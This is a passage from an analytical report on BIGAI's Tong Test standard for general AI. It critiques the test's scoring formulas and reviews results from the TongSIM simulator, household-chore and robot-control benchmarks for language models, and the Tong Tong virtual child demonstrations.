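|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 0.668 | 0.121 | 0.607 | 0.547 | 0.426 |
| Model 1 | 0.299 | 0.127 | 0.235 | 0.172 | 0.045 |
| Model 2 | 0.204 | 0.095 | 0.156 | 0.108 | 0.013 |

The ranking stays the same over the whole recommended range of λ, but the gaps between scores change. The children's mean accuracy is a little over twice that of model 1, while their score is about three times as high with λ = 1 and more than nine times as high with λ = 2. Ratios between scores therefore have little meaning, and a score is hard to interpret without the value of λ.

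The figures for children and models probably come from different kinds of measurement. A 2026 study by Peng, He and colleagues used the same eight tasks, and its results closely follow the pattern in the annex. The researchers scored each model by hand, giving 0 to 10 points for each of ten attempts at a task, but relied mainly on parents' judgments for the children. If the annex uses these data, its percentages for the models are not accuracies as the standard defines them, and 0.547 reflects what parents think their children can do.

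### When doing better lowers the score

The penalty has a sensible purpose, since an agent that does moderately well at everything is more general than one that excels at a single task, even if their averages are equal. But subtracting the standard deviation can also, oddly, lower an agent's score when it improves.

Model 1's best task is packing a suitcase, at 55%. If it packed perfectly and nothing else changed, its mean would rise from 0.299 to 0.355, but its standard deviation would double to 0.258 and its score would fall from 0.172 to 0.097. It would then rank below model 2, despite being better at five of the eight tasks. If its packing result instead dropped to 33%, its score would rise to 0.184.

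With λ = 1, an agent's score falls whenever it improves at a task on which it is already more than one standard deviation above its own mean. With λ = 2, half a standard deviation is enough. Even with λ = 1, an agent that does one of the eight tasks perfectly and fails the rest scores about −0.21, while an agent that fails all eight scores 0. Arda and colleagues avoid this by building their statistical model so that greater mastery of a skill can never reduce the predicted chance of success. The standard's drafters could similarly report the mean alongside the agent's worst category, which would still reveal specialists without rewarding any agent for getting worse.

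The penalty also partly reflects differences in difficulty between the tasks, which make anyone's results uneven. The children's standard deviation is almost as large as model 1's and larger than model 2's, though few people would conclude that model 2 is a more general intelligence than a child. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not equalise the difficulty of the eight tasks.

They also used different marking schemes for different tasks. For the jigsaw, 50 points means roughly that half the pieces are in the right place. For choosing gifts, it means that half the answers are right. For setting a table, it is a judgment of how neat and sensible the arrangement looks. A difference between two of these marks may reflect the marking schemes as much as the agent's ability. One remedy would be to divide an agent's mark for each task by the average mark of a reference group, such as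 six-year-olds who had done the same tasks in the simulator.

Chance also makes results look uneven. If an agent has a 30% chance of success at every task in all eight categories, and the tester gives it ten pass-or-fail tasks in each, luck alone will produce a standard deviation of about 0.13, and the agent will score about 0.17. With 100 tasks in each, the standard deviation will fall to about 0.04 and the score will rise to about 0.26. Because the standard doesn't set the number of tasks per category, testers who use more tasks will tend to give higher scores.

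### An agent that does nothing

Accuracy counts a task as a success when the agent correctly ignores it. This is partly reasonable, since a good household robot should ignore some tasks, such as handing scissors to a small child who asks for them.

But suppose a tester generates ten tasks in each category, five relevant and five irrelevant:

| Agent | Relevant tasks completed | Irrelevant tasks ignored | Accuracy |
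|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 50% |
| Does everything | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 50% |
| Makes some mistakes of both kinds | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 60% |

The agent that does nothing has an accuracy of 50% in every category, so its standard deviation is 0 and its score is 0.5 whatever the value of λ. That is nearly three times model 1's score in the annex and, with λ = 2, also higher than the children's. The comparison with the annex is not entirely fair, because the models there probably got no credit for ignoring tasks. Even so, a score of 0.5 could mean either respectable all-round ability or none. If 80% of the tasks were irrelevant, the same agent would score 0.8.

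One simple solution is to report the two columns separately. Another is to add the two shares and subtract 1. This gives 0 for the agent that does nothing, 0 for the one that does everything and 0.2 for the one that makes some mistakes.

The formula also gives every mistake the same weight, so handing scissors to a toddler lowers an agent's score as much as forgetting to put away a spoon. It is unclear how a tester should count a botched attempt, such as when a robot starts to clear the table and breaks a plate. The robot has neither ignored the task nor completed it correctly. Counting the attempt as wrongly completed would at least ensure that it lowers the score.

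The score is called task generalisation, which the Tong Test defines as the ability to carry over what an agent has learned to new tasks, settings or objects. But the formula does not separate tasks the agent trained on from new ones. An agent that had practised all eight chores for months would get the same score as one that performed equally well on first seeing them. To measure generalisation, a tester would need to calculate accuracy separately for familiar and unfamiliar tasks and report the difference.

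### The score for self-generated tasks

Tasks that the agent sets itself receive a score of:

αR + (1 − α)TC

R is relevance, or how closely the agent's tasks match a household's needs. TC is task coverage, the number of task types the agent completes divided by the number in the test. The suggested value of α is 0.5, which weights the two equally. Testers may choose another value if they report it and explain why.

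To calculate relevance, the tester first draws up a list of household needs, such as cleaning and safety, from expert opinion, user research or large-scale data. Each need has a weight w, and the weights add up to 1. A language model such as BERT then turns the description of every task and need into a vector. The relevance of one task t is its weighted average similarity to all the needs:

r(t) = Σₙ wₙ · cos(E(t), E(hₙ))

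E(t) is the vector for the task and E(hₙ) is the vector for need n. The cosine measures how nearly the two vectors point in the same direction, and is adjusted here to run from 0 to 1. R is the average of r over all the agent's tasks.

Averaging over every need favours vague tasks. Suppose cleaning, tidying and safety are equally weighted needs, each with a similarity of 0.2 to the others. One agent sets itself a task that matches the need for cleaning exactly, so its average similarity is about 0.47. Another chooses "looking after the home", which has a similarity of 0.6 to all three needs and so averages 0.6.

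| Task | Cleaning | Tidying | Safety | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact match for cleaning | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| "Looking after the home" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The vague task scores higher, although the precise one is more likely to get the floor clean. An agent that set itself three tasks, each exactly matching one need, would have a relevance of only 0.47. No task could score above 0.68 with these needs, and only a task midway between all three would score that high. Using each task's highest similarity instead of its average would fix the problem, because the precise task would then score 1.0 and the vague one 0.6.

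Coverage partly makes up for this. With α = 0.5, the agent with three precise tasks scores 0.73 in total if it completes all three types, while an agent that scores 0.60 for relevance and completes only one of the three types scores 0.47. But if a tester set α above about 0.83, the second agent would score higher.

A bigger weakness is that relevance depends only on the wording of the task and the list of needs, not on the state of the room. An agent that decides to wash the dishes gets the same relevance whether the sink is full or every plate is already clean. An agent that noticed the dangerous cup at the edge of the table, which Peng and colleagues use to illustrate self-driven behaviour, would therefore earn no special credit. A language model may well give similar vectors to tasks with opposite intentions, such as "take the scissors away from the child" and "take the scissors to the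 child", because they share nearly all their words.

Coverage is hard to apply as the standard describes it. The tester has to calculate a score for each category and then average the scores over all M categories, but coverage counts how many types of task the agent completes in the whole test. If the tester counts only the types within a category, and the category contains only one, coverage can only be 0 or 1. If the tester counts all the types in the test for each category, an agent that does exactly what is needed in every category will still have low coverage in all of them. A worked example for self-generated tasks might settle which reading the drafters intended, but the annex doesn't contain one.

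### What the standard leaves out

The eight parts of visual ability do not include motor skills or learning, two of the Tong Test's five abilities, and they cover language and cognition only as they relate to what the agent sees. The standard also has no levels L1 to L5, so a score of 0.172 does not correspond to any level in the original scheme.

However, the tasks still require movement. The annex assigns each of the eight to a single part of visual ability, and places the jigsaw, building with blocks, tidying a desk and packing a suitcase under the attributes and relations of objects. A model that recognises all the jigsaw pieces but cannot put them in place loses marks for vision. Assigning each task to one part of visual ability is a step back from the labels in the 2024 article, which at least recorded that a task such as clearing a table draws on several abilities.

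The value levels are also gone. The tester sets the weights for household needs, which reflect what people in the home care about, not what the agent cares about. An agent that tidies because it cares about the family therefore gets the same score as one that tidies out of habit. This may be enough for a buyer, since a clean kitchen is useful whatever the agent's motive, but it doesn't test values as Peng and colleagues proposed.

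The standard also partly returns to the fixed datasets that "The Tong Test" criticised. Testers may combine publicly available data with their own, and one typical task compares the label an agent gives an image with the correct label, much as ImageNet does. Testers may also vary how they calculate individual measures. This flexibility makes the standard easier to adopt, but two testers who both follow it could produce scores that aren't comparable.

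BIGAI does not use the new score on its own test site. *General Testing* still lists all six dimensions, including motion and value, while the *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System* ranks models by their plain average over the eight household tasks. With λ = 1, the standard's formula would lower the leading model's score from 24.53 out of 100 to about 3.

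## The simulated home and how current models scored in it

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 24.53, the highest in BIGAI's ranking, in a simulated home. Peng and colleagues say evaluators could also run the Tong Test with robots in real rooms, but they chose a virtual world for the prototype to keep down the cost of an open-ended supply of tasks. BIGAI has since built a simulator called TongSIM, which its researchers have used to test AI models on household chores and questions about what is in a room.

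### The planned platform

The design in the 2024 article has three parts:

- Infrastructure includes enough servers, databases and network capacity to run thousands of copies of the test at once. It also includes game engines such as Unity and Unreal, which draw the scenes, and a library of digital objects.
- The DEPSI environments are the worlds that the agent enters. They need programs that simulate sensors, physics and fine hand movements, plus two task generators, one for physical tasks and one for social tasks.
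- The evaluation tools are a display of intermediate data, which helps developers find out why a model failed, and a panel that shows how well it did on abilities and values.

People can take part through virtual-reality headsets, augmented-reality devices or an ordinary monitor. A participant might play a guest who changes their mind about dinner. This makes it harder to get the standardised, objective results that Peng and colleagues want, because two agents would face different guests, or the same guest in a different mood. An evaluator could give each participant a script, but a scripted guest is nearly as predictable as a program.

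The adapter supplies the abilities that a model lacks, turning it into what Peng and colleagues call a standard AGI model. For a text-only chatbot, the adapter might have to describe the room in words and convert the chatbot's decisions into steps and hand movements. The article sets no limit on how much of the agent the adapter may supply. Depending on its quality, the adapter could raise a weak model's grades or make a strong model perform badly.

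Peng and colleagues suggest that agents could also train in the scenes that evaluators use for testing. Even if every test used new scenes, an agent trained on the platform would know its furniture, physics and commands, and would have an advantage over an equally able agent trained elsewhere.

### TongSIM

Sun and colleagues described TongSIM in December 2025 and made its source code public. It runs on Unreal Engine 5.6, software best known for video games. Its 115 indoor scenes include flats, villas, cafés, shops and less typical settings such as medieval castles. The outdoor scene is one continuous city with schools, housing, shops, medical buildings and road traffic, so an agent can walk between districts without leaving the scene.

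The simulator has thousands of objects and 28 kinds of interaction. It records whether a device has power separately from whether its switch is on, so pressing the switch on an unplugged lamp doesn't light it. An evaluator could test causal understanding by asking the agent to get the lamp working. Other features make the simulated home easier than a real one. Handles and buttons have markers that guide the hand, and some objects have fixed docking points, so that a cup lines up under a water dispenser automatically. Rules or language models control the other characters, and people can join them in virtual reality.

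Sun and colleagues present five families of tests:

| Family | Task | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Clear up paper balls scattered over several rooms | People succeeded every time, a trained agent 60% of the time |
| Several agents | Collect supplies together after a flood | Average reward of 19.2 for the better training method, 14.8 for the other, −6.5 for random movement |
| Robots among people | Steer a robot dog through a crowd | 92.7 of 100 for a human driver, 43.1 and 10.4 for two planning programs |
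| Basic household tasks | Do eight kinds of chore | 24.5 of 100 for the best of 17 models |
| Advanced household tasks | Seat a group of guests | 47.8 for the best of ten models |

No agent took all five families of tests. Sun and colleagues tested small trained controllers and conventional planning programs in the first three families, and multimodal models only in the last two. The results therefore don't provide a profile of any one agent, which is what the Tong Test is meant to produce.

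The paper-ball agent often got stuck in narrow spaces and had trouble moving between rooms. This may be partly because it learned from a map of its immediate surroundings only about two metres across, which is little help in planning a route to another room.

In the flood scene, five agents search for ten supplies while avoiding moving hazards, and it takes two agents to collect each supply. One method trained the agents with a shared program that had information about the whole scene, while the other let each agent learn only from what it could sense. The first method did better, although in both cases the agents had only their own sensors after training.

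The robot dog has to cross a circular area with 30 pedestrians in it. Its score combines speed, success, collisions and how often it comes too close to people. One planning program reached the goal in 60% of runs and the other in 10%. Sun and colleagues conclude that such programs do badly because they lack social understanding. But the pedestrians move at random, so they have few intentions to understand, and the human driver may just have been better at spotting gaps. A comparison with a program that did reason about people would be better evidence.

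The seating test comes closest to what Peng and colleagues mean by a social task. The agent talks to guests to learn their preferences, explores the room, and then proposes and revises a seating plan. The test has 7,000 problems and 59 characters with family ties, friendships and quarrels. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, scoring 85.7 on conflicts between guests and 56.2 on social preferences, but only 40.6 on preferences that depend on the physical room. GPT-5 was best at prioritizing strong preferences, which it satisfied 15.4 percentage points more often than weak ones.

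Sun and colleagues interpret the pattern as confirming that spatial intelligence is the foundation of social reasoning in a physical setting. But every model did better on the social preferences than on the spatial ones, which shows that the spatial ones were harder, not that social reasoning depends on spatial intelligence.

### Seventeen models and eight chores

Zhang and colleagues reported the household results in September 2025, three months before the description of TongSIM. They chose eight activities familiar from early childhood and sorted them into three domains. Counting objects and selecting gifts test object understanding. Building with blocks, doing a jigsaw and working out what buttons do test spatial intelligence. Setting tables, tidying rooms and packing a suitcase are classed as social activity, although a person can do most of these chores alone.

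At each step the model receives a picture that joins three camera views, one facing ahead and one 45 degrees to each side. For most tasks it also receives a text list of each object's identifier, name, colour, position and type. The model replies with a sentence or two of reasoning and a command from a fixed menu. A command can be a single action, such as moving forward or picking something up, or a combination, such as walking to an object and picking it up. In the counting and gift tasks, the model receives only the instruction and the pictures, so it cannot read the answer off the list.

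The models were not retrained or given a separate memory, so the test measures what each one can do without the extra software that developers often build around it.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Best score | Average of 17 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting gifts | Name a suitable present, for instance for a sick friend | 69.06 (GPT-5) | 54.0 |
| Counting objects | Walk round a room and count the things or people that fit a description | 54.00 (o3) | 36.7 |
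| Setting tables | Arrange a cluttered dining table, desk or tea table | 28.68 (GPT-5) | 17.5 |
| Tidying rooms | Put objects where they belong | 23.22 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 9.5 |
| Building blocks | Copy a shape from a description or pictures | 12.50 (Doubao 1.5 Vision Pro) | 6.1 |
| Packing a suitcase | Choose and pack things for a trip or visit | 12.38 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 5.3 |
| Jigsaw | Arrange square pieces to match a picture | 8.00 (Grok 3) | 6.3 |
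| Buttons | Find out what each button in a room does | 5.00 (Doubao 1.5 Vision Pro) | 1.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest mean, 24.53. Llama 4 Maverick, with 14.48, was the best model with downloadable weights, and Llama 3.2 came last with 2.81.

The two tasks with the highest scores require only an answer in words. They account for 59% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's total, and its average on the other six is 13.4. The button task also ends with a written answer, but it has the lowest scores because the agent has to press the buttons and watch what happens before it can answer. Nine of the 17 models scored zero on it. The other scores are multiples of about 1.67, which would fit a set of 60 questions, so the best model may have answered only three correctly. Of the eight tasks, this one comes closest to testing causal understanding, one of the five features that Peng and colleagues require of an AGI.

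The jigsaw scores may mean very little. They all lie between 4.5 and 8.0 and bear no relation to the models' general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro came 15th, while Qwen-VL-plus, which was 16th overall, came second. Placing the pieces at random puts one in the right position on average, which would score 6.25 points in a 16-piece puzzle. If the puzzles were about that size, the models did no better than chance.

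The order of the leading models is also uncertain. Every counting score is an even number, which suggests 50 questions worth two points each. If so, one more correct counting answer would raise a model's overall mean by 0.25, which is more than the 0.17 gap between second-place Gemini 2.5 Flash and third-place o3.

Two of the six versions of the tidying task give the agent no instructions, and one of these leaves it free to explore. These two versions come closest in the study to the self-driven behaviour that the Tong Test is supposed to measure. Zhang and colleagues publish only one figure for all six versions, so readers cannot tell whether any model started to tidy without being told.

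### Setting a table, step by step

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an agent that prepares a dining table:

1. The test system tells the model that it is a young girl in a room and has three minutes to tidy a particular table for three people. Her hands are empty.
2. The model reasons that she must first go to the table, and chooses the command that moves her there.
3. The system sends the new view. The model notices three teacups in disorder and decides that arranging them neatly will prepare the table for three. It chooses the command that walks to one of the cups and picks it up.
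4. The exchange continues in the same way, with a new view after each command.
5. The model concludes that all the cups are in order and issues the command that ends the task.

The instruction identifies the table by its label in the simulator, so the model doesn't have to work out which piece of furniture is meant. It must still decide what a table for three should look like, where each cup goes and when the job is finished. In the example, it treats three cups as enough, though most families would also expect plates.

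An automatic system or human experts then judge the result without a list of required features, although the formal definition of a task calls for one. This allows for more than one good arrangement, but it makes a score of 28.68 hard to interpret. The model can also lose points by stopping too soon, since the episode ends when it decides the table is ready.

### A program that writes questions for an unfamiliar room

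BIGAI's second ranking comes from the task generator that He and colleagues published in February 2026. They wanted to test an agent in the particular home where it would work. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute because models may have seen them in training. The team cites an estimate that up to 33% of the images and text in such benchmarks also appear in training data.

The generator starts with no tasks at all:

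1. An agent wanders at random through a scene while the simulator records images, distances and the names and positions of objects.
2. Fixed rules turn these records into questions, for instance about how many chairs there are. An AI model writes the tasks that need instructions in ordinary language, such as finding a certain object.
3. A filter groups similar tasks and picks a representative of each group.
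4. The agent carries out some of the chosen tasks, which takes it to new places and produces new records, and the program makes more tasks from those.
5. The program takes existing tasks apart and recombines them. A task that asks for an object's name and position can become one that asks only for its name, and a search for a named object can become a search for an object shown in a picture.

Two rounds in ten scenes produced 87,876 tasks. People checked a tenth of the test set and judged all of those tasks valid and about 91% of them useful in the home.

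The test itself has 848 tasks of seven types. He and colleagues gave it to eight models and seven people. BIGAI ranks the participants by their plain average over the seven types:

| Task | People | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing how objects relate to each other | 89.0 | 94.0 | 80.5 |
| Counting objects in the scene | 84.8 | 81.0 | 65.7 |
| Counting objects reflected in mirrors | 83.0 | 98.0 | 88.0 |
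| Counting patterns | 80.4 | 78.4 | 70.1 |
| Naming an object | 74.5 | 42.0 | 40.6 |
| Judging whether an object is in view | 62.4 | 43.6 | 48.7 |
| Marking an object's position | 49.1 | 37.0 | 31.7 |
| Average | 74.74 | 67.70 | 60.76 |

The mirror questions raise the models' scores relative to people's. Most of the scenes contain no mirror, so the correct answer is often zero, and a program that always answered zero would do well. People tended to overlook the word "mirror" and count the real objects instead. Without these questions, the average falls to 73.4 for people and 62.6 for o3, and the gap widens from 7 points to about 11.

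The models fell furthest behind people at naming objects, where Claude Opus 4 scored 5% and GPT-4o 8%. He and colleagues attribute this to weak basic perception. But the scores are surprisingly low for models that can describe ordinary photographs, and the marking may have contributed. If only the simulator's own name for each object counted as correct, a model that called a sofa a couch would get no credit. Strict marking would also help explain why people missed a quarter of the names.

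The human average is a rough guide too. Seven participants are too few to represent people in general, and they scored 62% on judging whether something is in view, which suggests that some of those questions were confusing. The average also mixes two kinds of score. Position questions are scored by how much the box a participant draws overlaps the true one, and the other six types by the share of correct answers.

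### Why models come close to people in only one study

The seven types of task in He and colleagues' comparison each require a single answer about what is visible. Most of the chores that Zhang and colleagues set require many decisions in a row, and each decision changes what the agent has to deal with next. An agent that makes the right move 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting 20 moves in a row right. It can recover from some mistakes, such as dropping a cup, but only if it notices them.

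The two studies can be roughly compared on counting, which both tested, using the six models that were tested in both. All six scored between 23 and 48 points lower in the study by Zhang and colleagues, where the agent had to walk round the room. For example, o3 scored 54 there and 81 in the other study. The questions were different, and some of the harder ones asked what people were doing or wearing. Still, a model that has to move must find everything it needs to count and avoid counting anything twice.

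He and colleagues also ran 100 navigation tasks, which gave an agent up to ten steps to find an object. These tasks don't count towards the ranking totals, so the ranking measures how well models understand a room but shows very little about how well they act in it. Because interactive tests are expensive to run, they tried only GPT-4o, which succeeded in 62% of cases, and o1, which succeeded in 38%. GPT-4o sometimes gave up when it could not see the object from the start, or walked towards the object's reflection in a mirror. o1 often walked away from an object that was already in view.

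### Model, menu or clock?

The 17 household averages could be low because the models are weak or because the test gave them a poor way to act. Some evidence suggests the models are weak. They all used the same interface, yet their tidying scores ranged from 0.42 to 23.22. Even in choosing a gift, which requires no movement, the best model lost 31 points, although the right gift is partly a matter of taste.

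Other experiments show how much the interface matters. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models several ways to control the same robots and found that a model's score depended as much on the robot's body and the method of control as on the model. When models had to direct a robot arm's movements themselves, the best completed 5.5% of a set of kitchen tasks and several completed none. Models did much better when they supervised a separate program trained to move the arm. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* describes a test in which twelve leading models wrote programs to control robots. In a single attempt, none produced programs as reliable as those written by people, but extra computing time narrowed the gap.

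By this evidence, the menu in TongSIM should have helped, because it handles walking and grasping. But a menu can also hurt performance. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. The model succeeded 25% of the time on a simple test when it chose from a list of ready-made movements described in text, and 90% of the time on a harder test when it controlled the robot directly from camera images. These results, from one company's trials with one robot, suggest that a menu helps when it handles difficult physics for the model, and hurts when it prevents the model from using what it sees to correct a movement.

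The interface could cause a failure in the button task. A button may control a lamp behind the agent, outside the three camera views. The text list of objects would not help, because it does not include whether a lamp is on. An agent that pressed the button and saw no change might reasonably decide that the button did nothing. A clever agent would turn round and look, so the failure would still be some evidence of the model's limits, but weaker evidence than a score of zero implies.

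Response time may also have affected the scores. Berman and colleagues paused their simulator while the models were thinking, because many would otherwise have failed by reacting too slowly. Zhang and colleagues set a time limit but don't say whether the clock ran while a model was thinking. If it did, a model that took 30 seconds over each reply could issue only six commands in three minutes. Arranging three cups takes at least eight commands: one to reach the table, two for each cup and one to finish. A running clock would most disadvantage models that reason at length before they answer.

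The models tested in the simulated home also had no chance to practise. Berman and colleagues found that older and newer models did about equally well on their first try at simple control problems, but the newer ones improved much more with later attempts. A test without practice may therefore underrate the models that learn best, which is a problem for a programme that treats quick learning as central to intelligence.

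The most direct way to separate these causes would be to have adults do the eight chores with the same three views, object list and menu. If they scored 90, the models' low scores would reflect their own limitations, whereas a human score of 40 would mean that the interface was responsible for much of the problem. Zhang and colleagues skipped this step because they assumed that people can reliably do such everyday tasks. That is true in real kitchens but untested in a kitchen operated through text commands. The comparison would be easy to run in the simulator, where Sun and colleagues already had people clear up the paper balls and steer the robot dog.

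### Newer models in other tests

At the end of November 2026, the main table on BIGAI's test site still listed only models from 2025. The site describes the scores as task completion rates, which is wrong for several of them because they include partial credit. A model could score 5 on the jigsaw, for example, without ever finishing a puzzle.

Robot control has changed a great deal since those models came out. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can specify the exact positions a robot's gripper should move to. Earlier general-purpose models mostly gave high-level instructions to a specialised program. Astra still pauses for several seconds at a time to reason, which makes it too slow for most real work.

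Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot-control benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the three months to November 2026. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in its index, ahead of systems built for robots.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) is the closest recent counterpart to BIGAI's household test. It covers ten simulated household and light industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times in different scenes and can carry over only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes.

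| | Zhang and colleagues | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 | November 2026 |
| Body | Simulated human figure | Simulated Unitree G1 robot with 29 joints |
| Control | Commands from a fixed menu | Code that the model writes and runs |
| Practice | None | Five episodes per task |
| Best average score | 24.53 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 71.0 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Its score is higher than its success rate because failed attempts can earn partial credit. The model was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor.

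The two averages cannot measure progress between 2025 and 2026, because the tasks, controls and amount of practice all differ. No 2026 model has a published score on the eight chores. The results for separate tasks are more informative and very uneven. In the Artificial Analysis test, every model could walk the robot to a goal, but none could reliably load a dishwasher. Across all models, only five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 episodes, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

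Building with blocks, where BIGAI's best score was 12.50, is still difficult for some newer models. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* describes BuilderBench, in which an agent has to learn to control a robot that assembles a given structure. Agents based on models such as GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are older than GPT-6 Astra, got some of the blocks into place but failed the hard tasks, mainly because they did not try different strategies to learn what would work.

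TongSIM has a ready-made command for grasping objects, so a current model might do well on BIGAI's tidying and packing tasks and still be unable to load a dishwasher or put a sock in a washing machine. These chores also involve picking things up and putting them where they belong, but the model would have to control the grasping itself.

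## Tong Tong, the virtual child used to demonstrate the levels

In its household tests, BIGAI tells each language model in the prompt that it is a young girl in a room. BIGAI has also built its own agent for that role, a simulated child called Tong Tong ("Little Girl" in English), which looks three or four years old. At one exhibition, it wore a pink hairpin, a white T-shirt and pink shorts. Its values are meant to lead it to find things to do at home.

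Yan (2024) reports in *Say hi to Tong Tong, world's first AGI child-image figure* that BIGAI trained Tong Tong with two of its own systems, the operating system TongOS and the programming language TongPL. According to BIGAI, TongOS treats intentions, values and tasks as basic concepts, much as an ordinary operating system treats files and programs. TongPL is meant to help developers build agents that discover tasks and break them into smaller ones.

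### From the first exhibition to version 3.0

BIGAI first showed Tong Tong at an exhibition of AGI technology in Beijing on 28 and 29 January 2024, according to The Star's *Award-winning AI scientist who left US for China* (2024). The South China Morning Post's *World's first AI child unveiled in Beijing by award-winning Chinese scientist* reports that visitors could interact with the agent there. BIGAI also exhibited the Tong Test at the event.

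A larger audience saw Tong Tong three months later at the Zhongguancun Forum. *Impact of AI felt throughout five-day event* (Yuan, 2024) lists the agent among the achievements presented on 27 April, the forum's first AI Day. BIGAI describes its appearance at that day's session on general AI as a live demonstration, but Xinhua's *China embraces AI boom, diverse application scenarios* (2024), published two days later, describes a video. The two accounts may refer to different showings. The difference matters because the maker of a video can leave out failures that a live audience would see.

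News outlets reported on version 2.0 in October 2024, and BIGAI showed it at the next forum on 29 March 2025. Yin, Lu and Li (2025), in *World's First General AI Robot Expected to Reach Age-6 Level by Year-End*, report that this version had better reasoning and conversation and behaved more realistically. Tong Tong is a simulated figure, not a robot as their title suggests.

Version 3.0 followed in March 2026, with upgrades to spatial, cognitive and social intelligence, according to *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏*, an interview with Zhu (Xiaojing, 2026). At the same forum, BIGAI launched Tongnao ("Tong Brain"), software that connects such an agent to physical robots. BIGAI now also describes a range of products for elderly care, schools and emergency services as Tong Tong working "as a professional", so it is not always clear which system a claim about Tong Tong refers to.

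### What the agent did

Press reports describe three actions in some detail and a fourth only in general terms, but don't grade any of the four. The levels in the table are an interpretation based on BIGAI's chart and on the ratings Peng and colleagues gave to clearing a messy table.

| Scene | What Tong Tong did | Likely ability levels | Likely value level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picture frame hangs crooked | Straightened it | Vision L3 (spatial understanding) | 2 (tidiness) |
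| The frame is too high to reach | Found a stool and then straightened the frame | Also cognition L2–L3, motor skills L3 | 2 (tidiness) |
| Someone has spilled milk | Fetched a towel and wiped it up | Vision L2, cognition L3, motor skills L3 | 2 (tidiness) |
| A disagreement, not described further | Negotiated for a better outcome | Cognition L3 or higher (intuitive psychology) | Unclear |

The stool is the most informative of these. The agent has to recognise that it is too short, work out that standing on something would help, and put off one task to start another. An agent that had only learned to push the corner of a crooked frame would have been stuck. But developers could have prepared a routine for fetching stools, so it would help to know whether the agent would use a box or a pile of books instead.

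People rarely spill milk on purpose, and a liking for clean tables is enough to explain why Tong Tong cleaned up the spill, which the South China Morning Post presents as evidence that the agent can interpret human intentions. To test that ability, a scene would have to make the right action depend on someone's intentions. For example, a child might have poured the milk into a saucer for a cat, or a father might already be on his way back with a cloth. In both cases, an agent that understood the person's intentions would leave the milk alone.

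Negotiation would be a much better sign of social understanding, since a child who bargains for a later bedtime has to know what the parent wants. According to a second *Science* feature, published in September 2025 and cited by BIGAI, the older version of Tong Tong can negotiate and shows signs of developing judgment. The feature gives no details of what the agent negotiated about or with whom. The value behind the negotiation is also unclear, because an agent may bargain to get more for itself or to find an arrangement that suits everyone, and these motives would belong at different points on the value scale.

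BIGAI has made stronger claims about Tong Tong's inner life. In a video, the institute says the agent has its own joy, anger and sorrow, and the abstract of Zhu's ICLR talk describes it as self-conscious. None of the four actions requires feelings or self-awareness. A program can store a number labelled "anger" and change the agent's face when the number rises. This may make the simulation more lifelike, but it doesn't show whether the agent feels angry.

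### C, U and V

The Tong Test grades an agent's U and V. The framework that Zhu presented at ICLR adds C, the agent's cognitive architecture, which is how its mind is organised.

He and colleagues, who set out the framework mathematically, describe C as the modules in an agent's mind, each treated as a function, and the connections between them. One module might recognise objects in an image and pass the result to another that predicts what will happen next. Zhu told Xiaojing that the architecture limits which abilities an agent can develop. He argued that different animals have different architectures, and that no amount of data and training would take an animal beyond the limits of its own. He thinks the same is true of language models.

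U, the agent's grasp of how the world works, consists of potential functions. In physics, a potential function assigns a number to every arrangement of a system, and the system tends to move towards arrangements with lower numbers, as a ball rolls downhill. Such a function could express that a tilted glass tends to fall over. Zhu has also used U for skills, and the September 2025 *Science* feature uses it for the ability to perceive and act. It matters which meaning an evaluator has in mind when grading U, because an agent could know that a glass will fall without being able to catch it.

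The March 2025 *Science* feature, which BIGAI reproduces, describes V as a hierarchy of internal value functions. An agent that learns or revises its values moves to another point in the space that C, U and V define. Zhu also applies the idea to groups. His Large Social Simulator, launched in October 2024, uses anonymised data from a district of 1.18 million people and is designed to give each citizen, company and government its own C, U and V.

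The framework can describe almost any agent. A chatbot, for example, has an architecture, some knowledge of the world and at least a tendency to prefer some answers. This generality makes the framework useful for comparing designs, but it also means that describing Tong Tong in these terms is not evidence that the agent is generally intelligent.

### From spilled milk to a towel

In BIGAI's outline of the design, values generate plans and actions, which suggests the following sequence for the spilled milk. The details and numbers are invented.

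1. **Scene:** Modules in C turn the view from the agent's eyes into a description. There is milk on the table, a towel hangs on a rail, and nobody is cleaning up.
2. **Value:** V compares the present state with one in which the table is clean. The improvement is w × m, where m is the amount of mess and w is how much the agent cares about tidiness. If m is 5 and w is 0.8, cleaning is worth 4.
3. **Task:** The agent sets itself the target of a clean, dry table.
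4. **Plan:** U contains the facts that cloth absorbs liquid and that a hand can carry a towel. The agent uses these to plan a route to the rail and back, at an estimated cost of 2 in time and effort. Cleaning is worth more than it costs, so the agent goes ahead.
5. **Action:** The agent fetches the towel, wipes the table and looks again to check whether any milk is left.

If w were 0.2, cleaning would be worth only 1. The agent would still see the milk and be just as able to clean it up, but would leave it.

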